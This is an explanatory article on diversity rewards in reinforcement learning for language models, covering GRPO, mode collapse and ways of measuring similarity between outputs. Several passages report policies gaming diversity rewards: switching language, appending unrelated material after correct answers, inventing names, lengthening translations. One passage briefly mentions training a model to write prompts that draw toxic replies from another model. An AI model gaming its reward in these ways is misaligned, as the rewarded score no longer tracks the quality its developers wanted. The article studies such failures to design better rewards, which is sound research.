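# Diversity rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

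## Why reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. Developers first train the model on a large body of existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm changes the model to make well-graded responses more likely. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' mathematics, programming and instruction following, but it also tends to reduce the number of different responses a model gives to the same prompt.

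One remedy is a diversity reward, a term added to the grade that rises as a response becomes less similar to a set of other texts. These texts may be other responses to the same prompt, outputs from earlier in training, or earlier turns of the same conversation. Whether the remedy is worth using depends on how much it lowers quality. It can lower quality a lot, because a string of random characters is also unlike the other texts and would earn a high diversity reward.

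### From a grade to a change in the model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward is a number that scores a response. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and return 1 or 0. For essays or advice, developers use a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Training maximises the expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability under the policy.

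Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the algorithm works from samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, on which much of the work on diversity rewards builds, draws K responses to the same prompt. These form the group. Each response then receives an advantage, which sets how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

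The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a typical response would do. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe GRPO as replacing this network with the group's mean reward. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, but some researchers omit this step. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, omit it because the division amplifies noise when the reward is a finely graded score.

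If six responses in a group of eight earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the mean is 0.75. Without division by the group's standard deviation, each correct response has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one has −0.75. If all eight earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the rewards would not change the model.

Many training recipes also include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. PPO training for language models subtracts the penalty from each token's reward, while GRPO subtracts it from the objective as a separate term. Shen and colleagues regard the two as the same regularisation applied in different places.

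### Two equally good answers

Suppose the prompt asks for a shade of blue, and "navy" and "azure" each earn 1 while everything else earns 0. The expected reward is then the probability of navy plus the probability of azure. A policy scores 1 whether it splits its answers evenly between the two, answers navy 99 times in 100 and azure the rest, or always answers navy. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove more generally, in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, that every policy that puts all its probability on correct responses maximises the objective, however few of those responses it uses.

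The tie in the objective does harm because sampling during training upsets the balance between correct answers. Suppose the policy gives navy and azure 40% each and wrong answers the remaining 20%. The two correct answers will rarely appear equally often in a group (even eight tosses of a fair coin split four and four only 27% of the time). If a group has four navys, two azures and two wrong answers, each correct response has an advantage of +0.25, so the total push is 1.0 toward navy and 0.5 toward azure. After the update, navy is more likely than azure, and the next group will probably contain more navy than azure.

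Lochab and colleagues derive that, for two correct answers, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio is proportional to the advantage, to the number of samples per group (K), and to the gap between the two probabilities, so a wider gap grows faster. They compare the process to a Pólya urn, where each ball drawn is put back along with more of the same colour. An answer with a probability far below 1/K also rarely appears in a group. With eight samples, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups. In the rest, it receives no reward and loses probability as other answers gain. Lochab and colleagues also ran GRPO on a toy policy with three correct outputs, where they could read every probability exactly. Even from a uniform start, the policy ended up on a single correct output, which varied by chance.

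*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) reaches a similar result without sampling noise, given a small initial difference, and calls the collapse inevitable. That claim is too strong for a finite training run. The derivation gives each outcome its own adjustable score, whereas updating one answer in a language model also shifts related answers. When the correct answers all receive the same reward, their advantage also shrinks towards zero as wrong answers become rarer, which slows the drift.

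The KL penalty looks like the natural safeguard, but it preserves the reference model's preferences and does nothing to even them out. The policy that exactly maximises reward minus β times the penalty has a known form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

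When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel, so the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model favoured navy over azure nine to one, the optimum does too, and navy's probability rises by nine times as much as azure's. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this pattern reinforcement bias in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. Small differences in reward have an even larger effect. With β at 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, attributes the narrowing to the training target itself, because under a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards the target distribution already tends to be concentrated. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports toy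 experiments with eight random base models, in which nearly all outputs were valid each time but had almost no variety.

### How much narrowing there is

In mode collapse, a policy concentrates on a few responses even though others are equally good. Li and colleagues measured this in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real chat logs, using a reward model for quality. The number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08 on NoveltyBench, which counts answers that differ in meaning. In the same run, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%. The variety of its four-word sequences hardly changed (93.9% before training, 92.8% after), so counting word sequences would not have revealed the collapse.

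Reinforcement learning is not always the main cause, though. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. Preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse responses reduced it by another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning then restored 4. In the version trained for direct answers, the three stages reduced variety by 38, 23 and 5 points. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety.

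Averaging over 15 tasks obscures some large effects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage of the direct-answer model removed 37% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a verifiable reward that concentrates probability on the dominant correct strategy. Li and colleagues may have seen such a steep fall because their reward model graded every kind of prompt, whereas Olmo's rewards came from verifiers and had little bearing on tasks such as writing fiction. Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. When the researchers looked only at correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions, but only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of programming exercises.

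### Randomness of tokens, variety of answers, variety of turns

Researchers use the word diversity for at least three quantities. The first is the randomness of the next token, usually measured by entropy, which is zero when a single token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The second is variety among whole answers to one prompt, which collapsed in the Llama experiment. The third is variety over a conversation. A model playing an innkeeper might open ten separate conversations in ten different ways but offer the guest ale at every turn in each of them, and comparing only the openings would not reveal that repetition.

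The standard tools act on the randomness of individual tokens. Raising the sampling temperature flattens the next-token distribution. If the first token is navy with a probability of 90% and azure with 10%, a temperature of 1.5 raises azure to 19%. But the same flattening applies at every later token, including those where only one continuation is right. In a passage with 200 such tokens, where the right one has a probability of 99.9% and a single wrong one has the rest, the chance of getting them all right falls from 82% to 14%. *Differential Smoothing* lists high-temperature sampling among the remedies that often lower accuracy on a single attempt. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) adds that this randomness is local and may never produce different answers, since a model can vary its phrasing at every step and still arrive at the same idea.

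An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, times a weight τ, to the training objective. This is mathematically a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over all possible texts, so by the formula above, each text ends up with a probability proportional to exp(reward ÷ τ). At τ = 0.1, a correct response is about 22,000 times as likely as any single wrong one. But almost every prompt has far more than 22,000 wrong responses for every correct one, and together the wrong ones can take most of the probability. Lochab and colleagues offer a proof that, for a small enough τ, the optimal policy spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers and gives none to wrong ones. By the formula, this is exactly true only in the limit as τ goes to zero.

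In their own measurements, adding entropy to the GRPO objective lowered diversity. The share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem averaged 0.182 over four benchmarks with plain GRPO and 0.154 with entropy added. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, and hurt on the competition problems of MATH500. They attribute the difference to the number of distinct correct solutions per problem. In conversations, neither temperature nor an entropy bonus compares a turn with the turns before it.

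### The general form of the reward

A diversity term pays for difference directly. Most designs are variations on one formula:

total reward = quality + λ × diversity term − β × KL penalty

The weight λ sets how much difference counts relative to quality. The group of four navys, two azures and two wrong answers illustrates its effect. In this example, the diversity term for each response is the share of the other seven that differ from it, and the two wrong answers differ from each other. The example omits the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

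| λ | Total push on navy | Total push on azure | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | +0.64 | +0.61 | −0.63 |
| 1 | +0.29 | +0.71 | −0.50 |

At λ = 0.5 the two correct answers are reinforced almost equally, and at λ = 1 the rarer one is reinforced more. Meanwhile, the pressure against wrong answers weakens by a third, because each wrong answer is unlike everything else in the group and so receives the full diversity reward, which is more than any correct answer receives.

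The formula does not specify how to measure similarity, which texts to compare with, or whether the diversity reward should keep rising with distance or level off at a threshold. Quality and diversity also don't have to be added together; Li and colleagues multiply them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) keeps the sum but rewards diversity only when a response reaches a minimum quality score, and subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. When the diversity term depends on the group, subtracting the group's mean also changes the term's effect.

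The uses of varied output differ mainly in what counts as repetition. Creative writing and brainstorming need different answers to one prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* takes its name from a test in which 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue" from the trained model contained 40 distinct shades, compared with about 18 from the starting model, Qwen3-8B. Translators may want several faithful renderings of one sentence. In mathematics, variety helps when a model makes repeated attempts, because a second try is useful only if it can succeed where the first failed. Lochab and colleagues used a correction that gives larger updates to rarer correct solutions. It raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 64 attempts from 68.4% to 73.2%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed at about 34%.

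In role-playing, the repetition that does harm is within a conversation. Simulated users, which developers set up to test or train a chatbot, have to differ from one another and also avoid repeating the same complaint at each turn. In safety testing, a model that writes attack prompts is of little further use once it settles on a single successful attack, so it makes sense to compare each new attack with those it has already found. A question about Einstein's birthday, an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, has one correct answer, so a diversity term can only do harm there.

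## Choosing a measure of similarity

A diversity reward requires a numerical measure of how similar two texts are, and the policy learns to change whatever that measure depends on. If the measure is based on shared words, for example, the policy can earn the reward by using synonyms while still giving the same answer every time.

### Shared words

The cheapest measures compare wording alone. They break each text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters (a run of two is a bigram). Jaccard similarity divides the number of different n-grams that two texts share by the number that occur in either of them:

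J(A, B) = n-grams in both A and B ÷ n-grams in A or B

"The cat sat on the mat" has five word bigrams: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat on", "on the" and "the mat". "The cat slept on the mat" also has five. The two sentences share three of their seven distinct bigrams, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The paraphrase "A feline rested upon the rug" and the gibberish "lamp seven quickly of blue" share no bigrams with the first sentence, so both have a similarity of zero to it and would earn the full diversity reward.

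The length of the n-grams changes the result. With runs of four words, even the sentence about the sleeping cat has a similarity of zero, because every four-word run in the original contains "sat". With single words, its similarity rises to 0.67, but unrelated sentences also look more alike because they share words such as "the" and "on".

Self-BLEU is a related measure. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in one or more reference texts. With the sitting cat as the reference, the sleeping cat's share of matching bigrams is 3/5. Self-BLEU takes its references from the model's own outputs, so a high score means the model repeats itself. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used it to train a model that writes prompts meant to draw toxic responses from another model. Their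 reward subtracts each prompt's Self-BLEU, summed over several n-gram lengths, with every prompt written earlier in training as a reference. An n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any reference, so as references accumulate, a new sentence can look repetitive just because each of its fragments has occurred somewhere before.

These counts need no second neural network, and anyone can check them by hand. But they don't measure meaning, so a repeated idea in new words counts as diverse, and so can nonsense.

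### Closeness in meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A diversity term can use 1 minus this number as a distance. Hong and colleagues added a penalty on cosine similarity to their Self-BLEU penalty because Self-BLEU captures the form of a text but not its meaning.

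A good embedding model should place "a feline rested upon the rug" close to the sentence about the sitting cat, so the paraphrase loses most of its diversity reward. Gibberish such as "lamp seven quickly of blue" probably keeps its reward, because the model returns a vector for any string and nothing makes this one similar to the vector for the cat sentence.

Embedding-based measures compress every kind of difference into one number. Two stories can differ in plot, mood, setting or narrator, and the cosine doesn't show which of these moved the vectors apart. How much each one counts depends on the texts the embedding model learned from, which the person designing the reward usually didn't choose. These measures require only modest computation, with one pass of a fairly small network for each response, followed by some multiplication.

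### Equivalent or different

Li and colleagues replace the distance with a yes-or-no decision. Their method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), uses a classifier to predict whether two responses are equivalent, and puts equivalent responses in the same class. Each response's diversity term is the share of the other responses in its group that fall in different classes, the same kind of term as in the example with navy and azure.

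In their example, the prompt asks for a short joke about programming and the group has four jokes. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two resemble nothing else in the group. Each bug joke differs from two of its three groupmates and gets 2/3, while the others get 3/3. (Anyone implementing this should follow the example. The formula printed in the paper averages an indicator that equals 1 for equivalent pairs, which would reward repetition.)

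A classifier's training labels determine which responses it treats as equivalent. For open-ended prompts, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on NoveltyBench's human judgements of response pairs from 1,100 prompts. They needed a new one because NoveltyBench's own classifier could process only 512 tokens, and theirs can process up to 8,192. It matched the human label on 78% of 100 held-out pairs, about the same as the older classifier's 79%, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o did worse.

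For mathematics, they needed a different definition of similarity, because correct solutions to the same problem end in the same answer. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label two solutions as different if they used different methods, such as algebra and geometry, or differed in a crucial intermediate step. A classifier trained on these labels reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples. This accuracy measures agreement with another language model, so it doesn't show how often a mathematician would agree with the classifier.

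A classifier can treat a paraphrase as equivalent to the original, but it can't measure how much two responses differ. A string of random words and an essay with one new argument can each form a separate class and earn the same reward. The definition of equivalence also may not match what the user wanted. When Li and colleagues asked the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four times to pick a number between 1 and 100, it picked 53 every time. After DARLING training, it picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, and explained how it had chosen each number. If new information counts as a difference, two answers of 53 with different explanations may be put in different classes, which is of little use to someone who wanted a number.

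Classification takes more compute than embedding. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, and for open-ended prompts the classifier processes both responses of a pair together, whereas an embedding model processes each response once. Pairwise labels can also be inconsistent. If the classifier labels A equivalent to B, and B to C, but A different from C, the grouping step has to override one of the three labels.

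Li and colleagues tested whether a lexical signal could replace the classifier. They scored each response by the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other response in the group, and left the rest of the method unchanged. On open-ended prompts the two versions had similar quality. The lexical version won 53.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the classifier version 55.2%, while the lexical version was slightly ahead on creative writing prompts from ArenaHard v2.0. But on NoveltyBench the classifier version produced 5.49 distinct answers per prompt and the lexical version only 3.59, compared with 2.08 for plain GRPO. The classifier version also had slightly more varied four-word sequences (96.0% against 95.6%), although only the lexical version received a reward for them.

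The NoveltyBench result makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because the benchmark counts distinct answers with a model trained on the same human labels. The mathematics results don't have this problem, since a program checked the answers. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average scores on four sets of competition problems.

| Training reward | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 128 attempts |
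|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × four-word runs | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × classifier | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Rewarding lexical diversity raised the score over many attempts by one point and lowered the single-attempt score by one point. Li and colleagues found that the policy often earned this reward by switching language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty.

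### From pairs to a group

With embeddings, a group of eight responses still has 28 pairwise similarities, which the program must combine. The obvious method is to average the distances. Another uses only the distance from each response to its nearest neighbour, the response most similar to it. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant of the similarity matrix in a method called DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization).

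The entry in row i and column j of the similarity matrix L is the similarity between responses i and j. When every embedding has length 1, the diagonal contains only ones. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the embedding vectors, which is slanted if the vectors aren't perpendicular. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It equals 1 if the vectors are perpendicular, 0.19 if s is 0.9, and 0 if the vectors are the same, because the box is then flat. In larger groups, the determinant is also 0 whenever one vector is a weighted sum of the others, even if no two vectors are close. Chen and colleagues take the idea from determinantal point processes, which are probability models that make a set of items more likely the less alike the items are.

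Two sets of four responses show how the three methods disagree. In the first set, the responses form two pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, so the policy in effect gives two answers twice each. In the second set, all four responses differ moderately, with a similarity of 0.4 between any two. Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Measure | Two tight, distant pairs | Four moderately different responses |
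|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Determinant | 0.0004 | 0.48 |

Mean distance ranks the group with two answers, each repeated once, above the group with four different answers, because four of its six pairs are far apart and the two pairs of near-copies barely lower the average. The other measures give the opposite ranking. However, nearest-neighbour distance ignores everything beyond the closest response, so eight near-copies of one answer can receive the same score as four pairs of near-copies, although the second group contains four different answers.

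Chen and colleagues compared mean distance with the determinant by training models to recommend a city to visit and give a brief reason. They sampled 100 recommendations from each model at a temperature of 1.0. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the chance that two recommendations picked at random from the 100 name the same city.

| Diversity term | Different cities | Most frequent cities | Chance of a match |
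|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 94% |
| Mean distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 37% |
| Determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 29% |

With mean distance, two cities made up 85 of the 100 recommendations, the clustering expected from the geometry. The determinant did better, with 11 cities, but the improvement was smaller than that count implies, because three cities made up 86 of the recommendations and seven appeared only once. Most of the improvement over plain GRPO came from having any diversity term at all. The test used a single prompt, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

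The determinant causes a numerical problem. The training objective uses its logarithm, and a single pair of identical responses makes the determinant zero and the logarithm minus infinity. One repeated answer could then swamp any quality score. Chen and colleagues solve this by adding the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

group diversity = log det(L + I)

They prove that this quantity stays between 0 and the number of responses. For four responses, it is 1.61 if all are identical and 2.77 if all are perpendicular. In the example above, the plain logarithm is −7.83 for the two tight pairs and −0.74 for the four different responses. Adding the identity matrix changes these values to 2.21 and 2.57. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from about 7 to less than 0.4, so near-copies lower the reward much less.

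The weight of the identity matrix therefore affects training as well as the arithmetic. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a tenth in an instruction-following task, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

Volume describes the whole group, so training also needs a way to credit individual responses. DQO gives each response the group's diversity with it minus the group's diversity without it. In a group of two, each response gets log(3/2), or about 0.41, if they are identical, and log(4/2), or about 0.69, if their vectors are perpendicular.

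The diversity term adds little computing time. It lengthened each training step from 41.0 to 41.5 seconds for instruction following and from 21.0 to 22.5 seconds for story writing. The number of operations needed to compute a determinant grows with the cube of the group size, but groups rarely contain more than about ten responses, and most of the added work is the embedding. When Chen and colleagues tried other embedding models, the results changed little on most tasks, but the average quality score for news summaries fell from 11.1 to about 10.5.

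The determinant has the same weaknesses as the embeddings it is computed from. Irrelevant text can point a response's vector in a new direction, which increases the determinant. Chen and colleagues saw a policy exploit this in mathematics by adding unrelated material after a correct answer.

### Choosing what should vary

In all the measures so far, the wording, the embedding model or the classifier determines which differences count. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) instead named the features that should vary between stories and rewarded variation in those. They kept lexical and semantic metrics out of the reward because such metrics often miss variation in style and narrative, and because they are open to reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure. They used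 cosine distance only to evaluate the trained models.

Their method, DivLM, uses a language model as a judge to label each story's genre, style and tone and to list its named entities, such as characters' names. There are nine genres, including fantasy, horror, romance and a catch-all "other". Solati Dehkordi and Lampos derived these from the genres of 10,634 books on the website Goodreads, merging any two that overlapped with a Jaccard index of at least 0.2. A story's style is descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy, and its tone is humorous, somber or neutral. On 100 stories labelled by people, the judge agreed with the human labels for genre, style and tone 85.4% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 84.8% of the time.

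For genre, style and tone, the reward is highest when labels are spread evenly within the group. With ten stories and three tones, the most even split is four, three and three. A story scores 1 if three or four of the ten have its tone, and less the further the count is from this target. A further deduction applies if too many tones have the same target count. If all ten stories are somber, each scores 0.

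The formula can give the rarest tone the lowest score, which the paper doesn't discuss. In a group with five somber stories, four humorous ones and one neutral, the somber stories score 0.83, the humorous ones 1 and the neutral one 0.67. The neutral story scores lowest because a count of one is further from the target than a count of five. For tone, GRPO would therefore discourage neutral stories, even though more of them would make the group more varied. The classifier reward avoids this because a response alone in its class always earns the maximum.

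Named entities have no fixed list of categories, so they get a separate formula. For each name in a story, the program calculates the share of the other stories that also contain it. It averages these shares over the story's names, subtracts the average from 1 and raises the result to the fifth power. Suppose a story has four names. One appears in all nine other stories, and the other three appear in none of them. The average is 0.25, so the reward is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24.

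The policy could escape this penalty by adding names. With twelve more unique names, the average drops to 1/16 and the reward triples to 0.72, although the repeated name is still there. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos closed this loophole by capping the divisor, which is the number of names in the story, at the number that the original model typically uses. If that number is four, the twelve extra names leave the reward at 0.24. Stories without names receive the average entity reward of the other stories, so leaving names out brings no advantage.

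The cap worked in training. For each group of ten stories, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used an average of 28 different names and repeated 4.7 names. Training without the cap raised the number of different names to 62 and lowered the number of repeated names to 2.8. With the cap, the model used 26 different names and repeated 1.5. The researchers also tried a penalty for unusually high or low numbers of names, which still left 49 different names per group.

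The diversity reward is the average of the four scores, and a story receives it only if it reaches a minimum quality score. Before reinforcement learning, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the model on 18 million tokens of fiction. The next table separates the effects of the two training stages on Llama-3.1-8B, using ten stories for each of 100 test prompts. The third column shows the model after training on fiction alone. The last two columns show the model after reinforcement learning as well, with cosine distance as the diversity reward in the first and the labelled attributes in the second.

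| Average score, 0 to 1 | Original model | Fiction only | Cosine reward | Attribute reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre reward | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Tone reward | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Style reward | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Named-entity reward | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cosine distance | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Share of complete stories | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

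In more familiar units, the attribute reward raised the number of genres among ten stories from 1.9 to 3.4 and the number of tones from 1.8 to 2.5. The first four rows favour the attribute reward because they measure what it rewarded. Cosine distance is a fairer test because the reward didn't use it. The study halves the usual cosine distance, so 0.125 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75 and 0.226 to 0.55. Human-written stories for the same prompts averaged 0.297, a similarity of 0.41.

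The policy trained on cosine distance scored only slightly higher on cosine distance itself (0.230 against 0.226), and its variety of tone and style fell well below the level reached by training on fiction. The cosine reward substantially improved only one of the four attributes, genre (0.41 to 0.55). The attribute reward improved all four and also raised cosine distance.

The attribute reward accounts for only part of DivLM's result, however. Averaged over the four attributes, the diversity reward was 0.38 for the original model, 0.57 after the training on fiction and 0.71 after both phases. When the researchers skipped the fiction and applied the attribute reward directly to the original model, it reached only 0.45. They suggest that the fiction widens the range of stories the policy can produce, so reinforcement learning has more varied stories to reward. They also ran both phases on Gemma-2-9B,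 using settings tuned only on Llama, and its average rose less, from 0.43 to 0.61.

Three human evaluators also compared DivLM with two earlier methods, DQO and DDPO. DDPO is a form of preference training that gives more weight to examples that are far from other responses. The evaluators rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Cosine distance | Complete stories | Human rating: diversity | Human rating: quality |
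|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 98% | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2% | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 99% | 3.87 | 4.02 |

DDPO was the most diverse of the three by cosine distance, but hardly any of its stories were complete, and readers rated them far less varied than DivLM's. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people may be reluctant to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are bad. DQO's distance was close to the original model's 0.125. The determinant therefore did poorly, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because DQO ran mostly with its published settings and without the extra training on fiction. Readers didn't rate the version of DivLM trained on cosine distance, so we can't tell from the human ratings how much the choice of reward contributed.

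Labels limit the reward for gibberish, because a word salad still gets one of the three tone labels and scores no higher than any other story with that label. However, a list of invented names would get a high entity score, which is one reason the method also needs its quality threshold.

The main weakness of labels is that they miss similarities in anything not on the list. DivLM has no label for plot, so ten stories could differ in genre, tone, style and names and still all be about an orphan who finds a hidden door. Labels also take more compute than embeddings, since a language model has to read every story during training, and they don't carry over to other tasks. A reward for travel advice or simulated customers would need a new set of attributes and another check of the judge against human judgments.

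## Penalising similarity to other samples

A similarity measure can compare a new output with its group, meaning the other outputs sampled for the same prompt, or with an archive of outputs from earlier training steps. Penalising similarity to the group teaches the policy to vary its answers to one prompt, while penalising similarity to the archive teaches it to move on from what it produced earlier. Suppose a policy answers "navy" to every request for a shade of blue during its first thousand training steps and then switches to "azure". The new answers earn no diversity reward when compared within their group, because they are all identical. The first of them would earn a high reward when compared with the archive, which is full of "navy" answers.

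### Comparing responses within a group

When each response is compared with the others in its group, GRPO needs one extra operation between scoring the responses and computing their advantages. The training program measures how similar each response is to the others, then lowers the rewards of those that resemble the rest. A group of six needs only 15 pairwise comparisons, and the program doesn't have to store any responses for the next training step.

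Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, lower the rewards by division:

adjusted reward = reward ÷ (1 + sum of similarities to the other responses)

The similarities are cosines between embeddings from a small separate model. Suppose all six responses to a mathematics problem are correct. Four are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the other two have a similarity of 0.3 to every other response. Each near-copy's similarities to the other five responses add up to 3.3, so its reward falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 3.3), or 0.23. For each of the two unusual solutions, the similarities add up to 1.5, so the reward is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.40.

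Plain GRPO would give all six responses an advantage of zero. After the adjustment, and before any division by the standard deviation, the unusual solutions have an advantage of +0.11 and the near-copies −0.06. The update therefore makes the four near-copies less likely, even though they are correct. A wrong answer's reward stays at 0 however unusual the answer is, unlike when the diversity term is added to the quality score.

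Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 7,000 mathematics problems. The adjustment raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. It lengthened each training step from about 84 to 90 seconds.

These gains come from very few problems. In the GRPO comparison, nearly all of the improvement is due to two more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and one more on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. The benchmarks also score single attempts, so they don't show whether the model's solutions became more varied.

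A literary translation loses some of the original's richness when the model keeps to safe, common words. In *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to translate books between English and Turkish and between English and German, in both directions. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran GRPO on 5,000 sentences. The reward weighted COMET (a neural network's estimate of translation quality) at 0.4, BLEU overlap with a human translation at 0.3, diversity at 0.2 and a length penalty at 0.1. They added the length penalty because in early runs the policy earned more diversity reward by writing longer translations, which contain more distinct n-grams.

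They tested two diversity terms as alternatives. One is 1 minus the translation's average BLEU similarity to each of its groupmates, which they call a Self-BLEU reward. The other is a leave-one-out reward, which measures how much a translation adds to the variety of its group. If D is the number of distinct bigrams in a set divided by the total number of bigrams, then

leave-one-out reward = 0.5 + 5 × (D of the group − D of the group without this translation)

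with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1.

For example, a group might contain four translations with ten different bigrams each, where three are identical and the fourth shares no bigrams with them. The group has 20 distinct bigrams among 40, so D is 0.50. Without the fourth translation, D falls to 10/30, so the fourth translation gets the maximum reward of 1. Without one of the copies, D rises to 20/30, so each copy gets 0. The Self-BLEU reward also gives the fourth translation 1, but it gives each copy 0.33.

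The table compares GRPO without a diversity term, with the leave-one-out reward and with the Self-BLEU reward, in that order. The last column shows MTLD, which measures vocabulary diversity as the average length of a stretch of text before the share of different words in it falls below a set level.

| Direction | BLEU | COMET | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 21.2 / 19.4 / 21.1 | 0.805 / 0.802 / 0.806 | 133 / 155 / 145 |
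| English to Turkish | 10.0 / 7.2 / 9.0 | 0.782 / 0.799 / 0.805 | 202 / 1,102 / 1,086 |
| German to English | 28.2 / 26.9 / 27.6 | 0.789 / 0.785 / 0.789 | 111 / 122 / 127 |
| English to German | 19.6 / 18.1 / 19.7 | 0.782 / 0.779 / 0.778 | 199 / 198 / 193 |

The leave-one-out reward lowered BLEU by 1.3 to 2.7 points, while the Self-BLEU reward never lowered it by as much as one point. COMET hardly changed, except for a gain in English to Turkish. Both rewards widened the vocabulary in three of the four directions. However, the runs without a diversity term also gave more weight to quality, so Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör also ran a test that kept the other weights fixed and replaced the Self-BLEU reward with a constant zero. Compared with the constant, the Self-BLEU reward raised MTLD from 114 to 127 and lowered BLEU from 28.5 to 27.6 for German to English.

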